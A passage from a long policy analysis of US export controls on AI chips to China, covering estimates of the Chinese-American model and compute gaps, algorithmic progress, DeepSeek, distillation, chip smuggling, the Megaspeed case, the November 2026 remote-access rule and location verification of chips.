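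None of this is good evidence about a slowdown, because the promises that companies have kept were easy to keep. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer who would keep a hard promise keeps easy ones 95 per cent of the time, while one who would break a hard promise keeps easy ones 90 per cent of the time. An observer who initially thinks both kinds of developer equally likely, and sees one keep an easy promise, should raise the chance that it would keep a hard one from 50 per cent to only 51. If the developer breaks the easy promise instead, the chance falls from 50 per cent to 33.

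By that reasoning, Zhipu's lack of a framework outweighs the good sign of its safety team. xAI's and Google's delays also count against them, but less, because both companies eventually published. A company would make a real sacrifice if it promised not to train a model that it expected to put it ahead of its competitors. Chinese developers haven't made that promise in any form that outsiders could test, and Anthropic withdrew a similar promise when the competition became too strong.

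## Whether a shortage of chips slows Chinese AI

If Chinese developers' promises offer little assurance, the case for the controls depends on whether a shortage of chips slows them down. American companies have perhaps five to eleven times as much computing power as Chinese ones, yet the best American models are only about four to nine months ahead. Supporters of the controls stress the first figure and critics the second, but a large gap in chips can easily coexist with a small gap in models.

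### How far behind the models are

The most careful estimate comes from CAISI (2026), which tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had seen by May, and placed it about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI treated AI models like students taking an exam. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

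In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. CAISI estimated the abilities of 35 models from their results on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On its scale, every extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each give or take 28 points. If V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

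By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 matched American models released only two months earlier. The choice of tests explains most of the difference between those figures and CAISI's. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, V4 scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, they scored 44 and 78. Developers can train for public tests, sometimes unintentionally, because the questions turn up in their training data. CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in the result, but it chose its tests before it saw any scores, and it reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA result.

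Epoch AI applies a similar method to a longer record. On its capabilities index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

Many people thought China had closed the gap with American AI in July, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled his report on the model "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

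In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) found that how far Kimi K3 trails the US frontier depends on the index used. It was less than two months behind on the index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but 58 per cent of that index's weight goes to agents and short coding tasks, where Kimi K3 is strongest. It was about five months behind on Epoch's index, based on a preliminary score that scaling01 had to calculate. It did worse on hard mathematics than an OpenAI model from the previous December. Mowshowitz guessed in *On Kimi K3* that the gap was at least four months and probably six.

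Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 are open-weight models, so comparisons between open and closed models also help estimate how far Chinese AI lags. Epoch AI found that the best open models were an average of four months behind closed models in the first part of 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

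| Estimate | What it compares | Gap in months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | About 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models since January | 4 on average |
| UK AI Security Institute | Open-weight and closed models | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3, on Epoch's index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
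| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3, on Artificial Analysis's index | 1.2 to 1.6 |

Other reports express the gap as a percentage, which makes it look much smaller. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) said the gap between the top models had "closed almost completely", and Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) gives the Stanford figure as 2.7 per cent. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 per cent in June, down from 9 in May, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 per cent. These percentages don't convert into time. DeepSeek V4 is six points behind GPT-5.5 on GPQA but 34 points behind on PortBench. Any test on which the leading models score close to the maximum will show a small gap.

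The lead has probably grown since July. scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger models, and both have since released some. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months.

All these estimates measure how long ago an American model was as good as the best Chinese one is now. The time until China catches up matters more to someone who wants to fix software before attackers get the same tools. scaling01 expected Chinese models to reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview around March 2027, eleven months after its limited release, with a range of roughly nine to fourteen months. That forecast is based on trend lines and could easily be wrong, but eleven months is twice the backward-looking estimate for Kimi K3.

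### How far behind the chip supply is

The gap in computing power is harder to measure, because no government publishes a count and Chinese companies have good reasons to keep quiet about their chips. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The estimate is a projection, measured in TPP, from the two companies' product plans. Anthropic doesn't name its source, but the figures match a December 2025 article by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who compared the performance of the chips each company planned and the number it could expect to make.

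Those percentages mean that Nvidia makes 25 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026 and 50 times as much in 2027. But they compare only the two companies' annual output. Chinese developers also have older Nvidia chips, licensed H200s, chips from Huawei's domestic rivals, and smuggled or rented chips. The estimate also leaves out the Google and Amazon chips available to American developers.

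The American lead in usable chips is therefore smaller. The study behind Anthropic's other figure puts that lead at about eleven to one if Washington tightens its controls, so it should be lower while the gaps in the controls remain. A 2025 Epoch AI survey of large AI clusters found about 75 per cent of the computing power in the United States and 15 per cent in China, a ratio of five to one. But the survey covered only a fraction of the world's clusters, and it counted chips by location, so China's share leaves out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

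Nobody has a good current figure for the ratio of American to Chinese AI chips in use, but between five and eleven to one is a reasonable estimate. The ratio should rise if Huawei's output falls further behind Nvidia's and China can't make up the difference with imports.

### Turning a shortage into a delay

Amodei's guess that better methods make AI four times cheaper each year may be too low. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated the rate by putting models that had taken different tests on a single scale, then using data on training compute to separate the gains from better methods from those from bigger training runs. According to Epoch AI's summary of the paper, a given ability takes about six times less training compute each year.

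Suppose an American company trains a model with 10^26 operations and a Chinese company can afford only a tenth of that. A year later, better methods have cut the requirement to about 1.7 × 10^25, which is still too much. It falls to 10^25 after

t = ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 1.3 years

or a little over 15 months. This assumes that the Chinese company's methods improve as fast as the American one's, and that it gets no more chips. If both countries also triple their chips every year, as in the earlier illustration, China's effective computing power grows eighteenfold a year and the delay falls to just under ten months.

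| American advantage in compute | Delay if chip stocks stay constant | Delay if both stocks triple each year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 to 1 | 11 months | 7 months |
| 10 to 1 | 15 months | 10 months |
| 25 to 1 | 22 months | 13 months |
| 50 to 1 | 26 months | 16 months |

The delay grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the American advantage. In the last column, it is only nine months longer at fifty to one than at five to one. Each doubling of the advantage lengthens the delay by about three months, or by nearly five if neither side is adding chips. By this arithmetic, tighter controls would not put China many years behind. Nor does it follow that the controls have failed because Chinese models are only months behind, as is commonly argued, since that is roughly the lag the arithmetic gives.

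The agreement isn't strong evidence for the sixfold estimate, because a different ratio combined with a different rate of progress could give the same delay. The rate is very uncertain. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at the most efficient model to reach each level of ability that an earlier model had already reached, and found that the compute required fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. At those rates, and with no new chips, a tenfold shortage causes a delay of only seven to ten months.

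A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* replied that the result came mostly from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. The commenter argued that both companies had used huge amounts of compute to make up for poor methods, which made anyone who followed them look much better by comparison. This is a fair criticism of the estimate. It hardly matters to a Chinese developer why the leader was wasteful, but the developer can't count on the next leader being wasteful too.

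The assumption that the follower gains the new methods may also be wrong. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many methods help more in larger training runs. In an example with invented numbers, one method saves 10 per cent in a small run and makes a large one four times as efficient. A developer with few chips therefore gets less from the same published paper. Suppose American methods improve sixfold a year but Chinese developers, on their smaller runs, gain only fourfold. With the tenfold shortage and constant chip stocks, China starts 20 months behind and is 27 months behind two years later. The constant shortage produces a growing lead, as Anthropic predicts. There is little sign of this so far, since the gap on most measures was no larger in mid-2026 than its average since 2023.

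### DeepSeek

Both sides use DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, as their example. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s in 2.788 million chip-hours, or 57 days. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.6 million. Meta had used about 31 million H100-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, which came out five months before V3, and V3 matched or beat it on most tests.

DeepSeek's engineers saved computing in three main ways. Their V3 model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each fragment of text. Much of its training used 8-bit numbers instead of slower 16-bit ones. They also set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 chip to manage data traffic between chips, so that the others could keep calculating despite the slow connections that had made the H800 legal to export. Only this last step was a response to export controls; the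 other two would have been worth doing with any chip.

The $5.6 million covered only the final training run. It left out earlier research and trial runs, as DeepSeek itself said, along with salaries and the price of the chips. DeepSeek later put the extra cost of R1, the reasoning model it built on V3 and released in January 2025, at $294,000, using 512 H800s. That figure has similar limits. Amodei's essay on DeepSeek repeats a report that the company had about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth roughly $1 billion. If all of them had been H800s, they could have done the whole V3 run in a little over two days. Whatever the exact number, training V3 was a tiny part of what DeepSeek used its chips for.

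Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until late 2023, so these models don't show that a company can do without advanced American chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He guessed that Chinese developers needed up to four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result, because their methods and their use of data were each about half as efficient. Judging by V3, DeepSeek closed that gap within months. But it still had fewer chips, and in December 2025 it blamed a lack of training compute for the narrower general knowledge of its V3.2 model.

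DeepSeek's position in 2026 is less impressive than when it released R1, four months after OpenAI first showed a model of that kind. V4 was eight months behind by CAISI's measure, though it cost less to run than the nearest comparable American model on five of seven tests. V4 is also imperfect evidence of how the controls affect Chinese AI, because Anthropic cites US government and press reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned American chips.

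DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips, starting with running models rather than training them. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, reported in June that Chinese chips were good at running models but that their makers were struggling with the far more complex job of training. By December DeepSeek was serving a smaller model, V4.1 Flash, on Huawei's Ascend chips, and it published the code it used, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). It reportedly plans to train its next large model, V5, mainly on the Ascend 950. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, calls this a crucial test for a Chinese alternative to Nvidia.

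DeepSeek's partnership with Huawei looks more like a necessity than a sign that DeepSeek no longer needs Nvidia. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, a study from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Shan and Patel (2026) write that DeepSeek "has models but cannot buy the compute it needs", though they think Huawei's software is already mature.

Other Chinese developers say similar things. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave Chinese companies less than a 20 per cent chance of overtaking OpenAI and Anthropic within three to five years. Tang Jie, who founded Zhipu, said at the same conference that the gap might be widening. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying American chips to China "huge, really huge".

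A Chinese developer that is behind has an obvious reason to blame a lack of chips, and a company that wants to buy American chips has a reason to tell Beijing that it needs them. Chinese officials and state media, who call the controls futile, have the opposite incentive. The developers are more believable, because they know how many chips they have and admitting a shortage can't help them with investors. Their statements are good evidence that the shortage exists, but only fair evidence of how many months it has set them back.

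### Learning from the leader

A follower also needs less computing power because others have already found out what works. OpenAI kept the method behind its first reasoning model secret when it released the model in September 2024, but the release showed that a model could get much better at mathematics by practising long chains of reasoning. DeepSeek published a working method the following January. Much other research is public from the start. American companies publish less than they used to, but Chinese companies publish a lot, and DeepSeek's papers are useful to both Moonshot and Anthropic.

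Distillation gives a follower more direct help. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, discards the bad answers, and trains its own model on the rest. The stronger model can also grade the weaker one's work. Either way, the weaker model avoids the expensive part of much modern training, which is trying thousands of bad solutions to find a good one.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens (an invented figure), the total would be 32 billion, about 0.2 per cent of the 14.8 trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek's V3. Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, can't at that scale replace the first and largest stage of training, when a model learns from ordinary text. It could still help substantially in the later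 stages, where a small number of good examples can have a large effect. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, so copying Claude can hardly be the main reason for DeepSeek's success. DeepSeek has denied deliberately training R1 on OpenAI's outputs, though it accepts that web pages in its training data contained some.

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, has said that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's technology, and Kimi K3's results fit that accusation. The Decoder notes that in tests by the UK and US institutes, Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than its general scores would suggest. This could be because it copied American models' answers to ordinary questions, or because its developers concentrated on popular benchmarks. scaling01 tried to date large-scale distillation by looking for a sudden acceleration, and found that Chinese models had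 improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025. scaling01 considered this weak evidence, because catching up is easier than leading even without distillation.

American companies try to stop distillation by closing suspicious accounts and hiding their models' full reasoning from users. Anthropic wants Congress to make clear that these "distillation attacks" are illegal, and wants American developers to share information about them with each other and the government. The White House has published a memo on the subject, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill.

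These measures will be hard to enforce, because a question asked to train a model looks much like one from a paying customer. An effective crackdown would test whether distillation has been holding the gap down. If it has, the gap should widen during 2027 even if China's supply of chips doesn't change. Anthropic adds that controls on chips and on distillation support each other, since a company needs chips to train on the answers it collects.

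### What Kaplan's figures mean for the controls

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which Anthropic published on 4 December 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, writes that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders' estimates had generally been too high. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

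On LessWrong, backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the total includes reinforcement learning, and thinks the figure is very bad news for attempts to slow the spread of AI by monitoring large clusters. Another user replied that Anthropic's largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could still be above the threshold.

A limit of 10^26 operations is within China's reach. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 50,000 H100s would finish such a run in about two months. So if chips mattered only for the final training run, several Chinese companies could already match most of the Claude models of 2026, provided they knew how. The controls evidently haven't denied these companies the necessary number of operations. The companies lack the methods, so it matters a great deal how developers find methods.

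Companies find better training methods mostly by experiment. Suppose one idea in fifty improves training, and testing an idea takes one per cent of the computing power of a full training run. A company with enough chips for 1,000 tests a year finds 20 improvements, using as much computing power as ten full runs. A company with a tenth of the chips finds two, and has to get the other 18 from papers, new employees or the leader's models. Running smaller tests would not solve the problem if Davidson is right about scale. A method that saves only 10 per cent in a small run would look hardly worth adopting, and only a company with enough chips for a big test would learn how much it saves at larger scale.

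*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which spending on compute also produces better algorithms, so a slowdown in compute slows AI progress both directly and by slowing algorithmic improvement. The assumption is plausible but hard to check, because compute and capability have both grown at steady rates for years, which makes it hard to tell from the data which one drives the other.

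Kaplan's admission that algorithms produced most of the progress is more credible than the claim that compute is vital for research. Anthropic campaigns for chip controls, and only the claim about compute helps that campaign. Kaplan's figures don't establish that claim, but companies' spending provides independent support for it. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024 and $2 billion on running its models. It also estimated that most of the research money went to experiments and models OpenAI never released, with a much smaller share going to final training runs.

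Kaplan's account therefore changes the case for the controls more than it weakens it. The controls don't seem to have limited the size of Chinese models, the effect many people imagined in 2022. The chip shortage could still be slowing Chinese developers' discoveries, but it loses much of this effect whenever a discovery leaks.

### Experiments and users

Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that OpenAI has computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s, based on the company's disclosures about the power its data centres draw. If OpenAI used all of it on one training run, it could finish 10^26 operations in under two days. It can therefore make several attempts at a model, discard the failures and still have most of the year for other work. A company with 50,000 H100s has to stop almost all other work for two months to complete the same run, and it loses that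 time if the run fails.

Serving customers and training new models compete for the same chips. Training a model takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, or fragment of text, and running it takes about two. Serving users has therefore taken as much computation as training once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For DeepSeek V3, that is about 44 trillion tokens. If 100 million people each used 10,000 tokens a day, which is not much for a coding agent, the model would reach that total in 44 days. Serving users would match training in chip time even sooner, because chips are idle more of the time, waiting for memory, when running a model than when training one.

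Lin described this problem in January. He said OpenAI could put a massive amount of computing into research on its next generation of models, while at Alibaba just serving customers used up most of what it had. DeepSeek ran short of servers as soon as R1 made it famous, so it stopped selling credit to business customers for nearly three weeks in February 2025.

Publishing a model's weights reduces the number of chips a developer needs, because anyone with their own chips can then run the model. American cloud companies have done so with DeepSeek's. The developer gets the reputation without having to serve all the users, but it gives up most of the revenue, which it needs to buy more chips.

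The shortage will matter more if AI systems take over AI research. Two countries could then have equally good models, with similar benchmark scores, while one has enough chips to run ten times as many copies and so has ten times as many researchers.

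## Whether smuggling and overseas rental defeat the controls

How far a chip shortage holds Chinese developers back depends on how many chips they can use, including the many that never went through the licensing system. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled chips and chips used remotely probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. That figure combines smuggling, which was always illegal, with remote use, which was mostly legal until November 2026.

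### Smuggling and renting

Smuggling, or diversion, means moving a controlled chip to a forbidden user, usually with false papers and a buyer in a third country. With rental, the chip stays in a country such as Malaysia, and a Chinese company uses it there or over a network. The Wall Street Journal reported that in March 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Kuala Lumpur with suitcases full of hard drives and trained an AI model on about 300 rented servers containing Nvidia chips. Under BIS's 2009 opinion, nobody needed a licence for this.

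Whether a deal was legal could depend on who owned the buyer. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary needed a licence to get the best chips, but an independent Malaysian company could buy them freely and rent them all to the same Chinese company.

A rented chip is about as useful as a smuggled one for training a commercial model. It is much less useful to an army, because the owner can see who the customer is and cut off access. Politicians tend to treat smuggling and rental as the same problem. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, the chairman, Tim Scott, complained of companies using smuggling and remote access to "evade or outright violate" the controls, according to the transcript published by Hendrix. Better enforcement can address violations, but it cannot stop companies from doing what the rules allow.

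### Court cases and early estimates

The best evidence of smuggling comes from criminal cases. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. Prosecutors said workers in American warehouses had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company. Singapore police charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers worth about $390 million that had gone on to Malaysia.

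A much bigger case followed in March 2026, when US prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro. The prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, and that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. The accused allegedly filled a warehouse with dummy servers to fool inspectors.

Criminal cases show that smuggling happens and how it works, but they give only a minimum for its scale. The Texas scheme involved about 5,300 chips, assuming a price of $30,000 each. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in June 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Grunewald co-wrote the report. A month later, the Financial Times estimated that at least $1 billion of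 restricted Nvidia chips had entered China in three months.

### SemiAnalysis's 1.5 gigawatts

The largest recent figure comes from SemiAnalysis, where Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* on 12 November that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. The total excludes chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules, such as the H20. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) published some of the evidence in *No Red Flags* on 4 December.

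Public evidence of smuggling includes a mismatch in trade statistics. Taiwan records the country to which it ships a server, while China records the country where the server was made. If a Taiwanese server goes to Malaysia and then to China, Taiwan counts an export to Malaysia and China counts an import from Taiwan. The value of the servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports exporting to China.

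That ratio alone is weak evidence of smuggling, because ordinary servers, which need no licence, and licensed H200s also travel through third countries. Nanos and colleagues therefore look at prices. In the Indonesian and Malaysian figures, the average value is between $350,000 and $450,000 a server, and it rose sharply in 2026. Only a server full of AI chips costs that much. The average is even higher than for servers going to the United States, which shows that AI servers make up a larger share of Malaysia's server trade with China than of its server trade with the United States, though not necessarily a larger number. Nanos and colleagues value the trade with China at about $11 billion or more in 2026.

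This method seems sound for showing that many AI servers reached China through Southeast Asia, but the statistics don't identify the chip inside a server, the server's final user, or whether anyone held a licence. They may also miss smuggled goods, since an importer who has disguised a server for American inspectors might declare it falsely in China too.

They also fall far short of 1.5 gigawatts. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, $11 billion buys 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips. If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of servers, networking and cooling, the chips would draw 0.44 gigawatts, less than a third of the total. The rest may have arrived in earlier years or by other routes. SemiAnalysis believes the largest source is re-export from the United States, but its evidence is in a database it sells. Its articles promote that database, so a striking number helps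 it sell subscriptions. It would also lose customers if its numbers were often wrong, but outsiders can't check this one.

Converting gigawatts to chips adds further uncertainty. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* implies a kilowatt for each chip. That is about right for a B200 alone, but a data centre also has to power everything around the chip, and SemiAnalysis doesn't explain which of these its figure covers. The last column here uses TPP to express each possibility as a number of H100s:

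| If the chips are | and 1.5 GW covers | Power per chip | Number of chips | Equivalent in H100s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100s | the whole data centre | 1.4 kW | 1.1 million | 1.1 million |
| H100s | the chips alone | 0.7 kW | 2.1 million | 2.1 million |
| B200s | the whole data centre | about 2 kW | 750,000 | 1.7 million |
| B200s | the chips alone | about 1 kW | 1.5 million | 3.4 million |

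The low end is somewhat more than the 880,000 chips that BIS had approved for sale to China by May. The high end is twice Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's total. Even the low end is several times the think tank's estimate for 2024. That is possible, because the range covers more years and smuggling seems to have grown.

### Megaspeed

The case of Megaspeed, the Singapore company that Bessent complained about, turned chip smuggling into a political scandal, although nobody has yet proved that the company smuggled anything. Grunewald cites a Bloomberg report that Megaspeed bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. At the same price per server, the purchase would amount to about 92,000 chips. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, mentions reports of $12 billion in deals, which Alice Huang,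 then a Megaspeed executive, helped arrange.

Megaspeed could lawfully rent chips to Alibaba if it was really a Singaporean company. Grunewald calls it "nominally Singaporean", with deep ties to China. If its ultimate parent was Chinese, sales of chips to it needed licences even if every chip stayed in Southeast Asia. The more serious allegation is that some of the chips went on to China.

Singapore has been investigating Megaspeed since February 2025, including for possible false declarations about server purchases. According to the Associated Press' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe* (2026), the authorities also questioned Alice Huang and withheld her passport. They suspected she had given inaccurate information to play down her role but concluded they had too little evidence that she had committed a crime. Megaspeed says its business is lawful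 and that Huang left the company in August 2025. It has hired outside lawyers to investigate.

The case reached Nvidia in November 2026, when its board began investigating Jensen Huang after he admitted a relationship with Alice Huang, whom US officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. He resigned within days but was back by 25 November, and President Trump had said there was "no reason to believe" his return endangered national security, according to *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia as questions swirl about Megaspeed* (2026). The US government had meanwhile blacklisted Megaspeed and its affiliates, which now need a special licence to do business in the United States. The blacklisting was an administrative decision, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

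Nvidia's relationship with Megaspeed matters to the controls mainly because it raises the question of how carefully Nvidia checked a very large customer. Grunewald cites press reports that Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the Commerce Department officials investigating Megaspeed and that the Justice Department later took over the investigation, though this sequence doesn't show that the first event caused the second.

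Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that he knew of no evidence of diversion. Mollman and Feldman report that on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He thought this happened after Nvidia had sold the chips to server makers. The admission is significant because Huang had the most reason to deny the smuggling, but he gave no figure.

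Huang's denial covered only what he and Nvidia believed. In his written statement, he said he believed that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer "it believed was diverting or would divert" them, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so. US export rules set a stricter standard, under which a seller "knows" something if it is aware of a high probability of it and deliberately looks away. Whether Nvidia knew of diversion in that sense depends on what its staff saw and asked. A Justice Department official told Newsweek on the day of the hearing that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. Nvidia is still investigating companies linked to Megaspeed, some of which it learned about from the press.

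When Senator Andy Kim asked about firms that rent out computing power, Huang replied that their users were "not my customers" and that identifying them was a real problem. A chipmaker can't easily see who logs in to somebody else's data centre, but the data centre's owner can, and since November the owner has been legally required to find out.

### The remote-access rule

The rule that took effect on 19 November lets a data centre supply Chinese companies with computing power up to a total TPP of 12,000,000 without a licence. That is equivalent to about 760 H100s, at a TPP of 15,832 each, or about 330 B200s. The 300 servers in Kuala Lumpur would have totalled roughly three times the limit if each held eight chips of the H100's class.

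An operator can't avoid the limit simply by dividing its chips among several buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule counts "linked" data centres together, meaning sites whose networks let them share work and copy data as a single system. The rule also still applies after the chips are sold. If a data centre bought them for local customers and later takes on a large Chinese customer, it needs a licence for the change of use. BIS will review applications case by case.

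Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that carry on without one will "face future export restrictions", which presumably means they couldn't buy more American chips. That would do little to deter an operator that already has all the chips it needs.

BIS controls the chips rather than their rental, probably because of its own earlier opinions. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* finds that the rule narrows BIS's earlier position without entirely overturning it. The new requirement doesn't apply to a chip in Texas, because that chip has never been exported. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may still build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

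Companies and commentators dispute several other points:

- **Past rentals.** The rule makes statements about the legal status of earlier arrangements with Chinese customers that Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable". Operators who relied on the opinions of 2009 and 2014 have good reason to object if BIS now treats their contracts as violations.
- **The threshold.** Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, considers it so low that it covers almost any AI data centre. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 760 H100s would need more than a year for a training run of 10^25 operations.
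- **Recommendation systems.** The rule exempts the systems that choose products or videos for users of online shops and social media. They run on the same chips as other AI models, so a Chinese internet company could claim the exemption and then use the chips for something else.
- **Authorship.** The Bureau of Industry and Security announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS still has to enforce it.

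A low threshold does have a purpose because many small rentals add up. Suppose twenty unconnected operators each rented 700 H100s to the same Chinese company. None would reach the limit, but the company would have 14,000 chips. It would struggle to train one large model across so many sites, but it could easily use the chips to serve customers or run separate experiments. With a higher threshold, it could rent the same number of chips from fewer operators.

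The rule's other main part requires a licence for chips going to Malaysia and four other countries, to curb both smuggling and rental. The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower standing under US export rules. These threats might persuade Malaysia to inspect more warehouses, but they wouldn't stop smugglers from buying chips inside the United States, which SemiAnalysis believes is the larger problem.

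### The first weeks

The rule had effects within days. Nvidia told its partners in the region that it was pausing shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Dell and Super Micro told customers there they could not deliver servers already ordered, and that data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips. Those chips should be monitored, because a hurried sale could make it easier for smugglers to get them.

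Banks now help enforce the controls too. The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026) reports that lenders examining a $48 billion lending boom are delaying loans and asking borrowers to prove they hold US export licences before they can draw money to buy chips. Banks have a strong reason to ask who the data centres' tenants are because they could lose their money, and they can afford more staff to do so than BIS can.

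Southeast Asian countries bear much of the burden. Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026), and projects that depend on Chinese customers are now at risk. The licence requirement also delays buyers in the region that have no Chinese customers. It is too early to tell how much computing power Chinese companies have lost, because existing providers can keep serving them until February.

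### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act, which has not yet become law, would require controlled chips to have a way to verify their location. It would also require exporters to tell BIS if they learn that chips have been diverted. Nvidia has already developed location-verification software called Fleet Intelligence, though Huang told the senators that some customers and countries might not accept it.

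One method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a random number to the chip, which signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if the reply takes t seconds, the chip can be no further away than

d = 200,000 × t / 2

kilometres. A reply in 5 milliseconds puts the chip within 500 kilometres. If the server is in Singapore, the chip could be in a Malaysian data centre but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away and would take at least 26 milliseconds.

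A fast reply proves that a chip is nearby, but a slow one doesn't prove that it is far away, since a congested network also delays replies. Chips that are broken or switched off don't reply at all. BIS would therefore get a list of suspicious chips that someone would have to go and look for. A smuggler who extracted a chip's key, as researchers have done with server processors, could also use an ordinary computer in Malaysia to answer for the chip in China. Doing this for thousands of chips would be a lot of work.

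Even a perfect location check would not detect overseas rental, because a chip that Alibaba rents in Malaysia is in its declared location.

### A law on remote access, and people to enforce it

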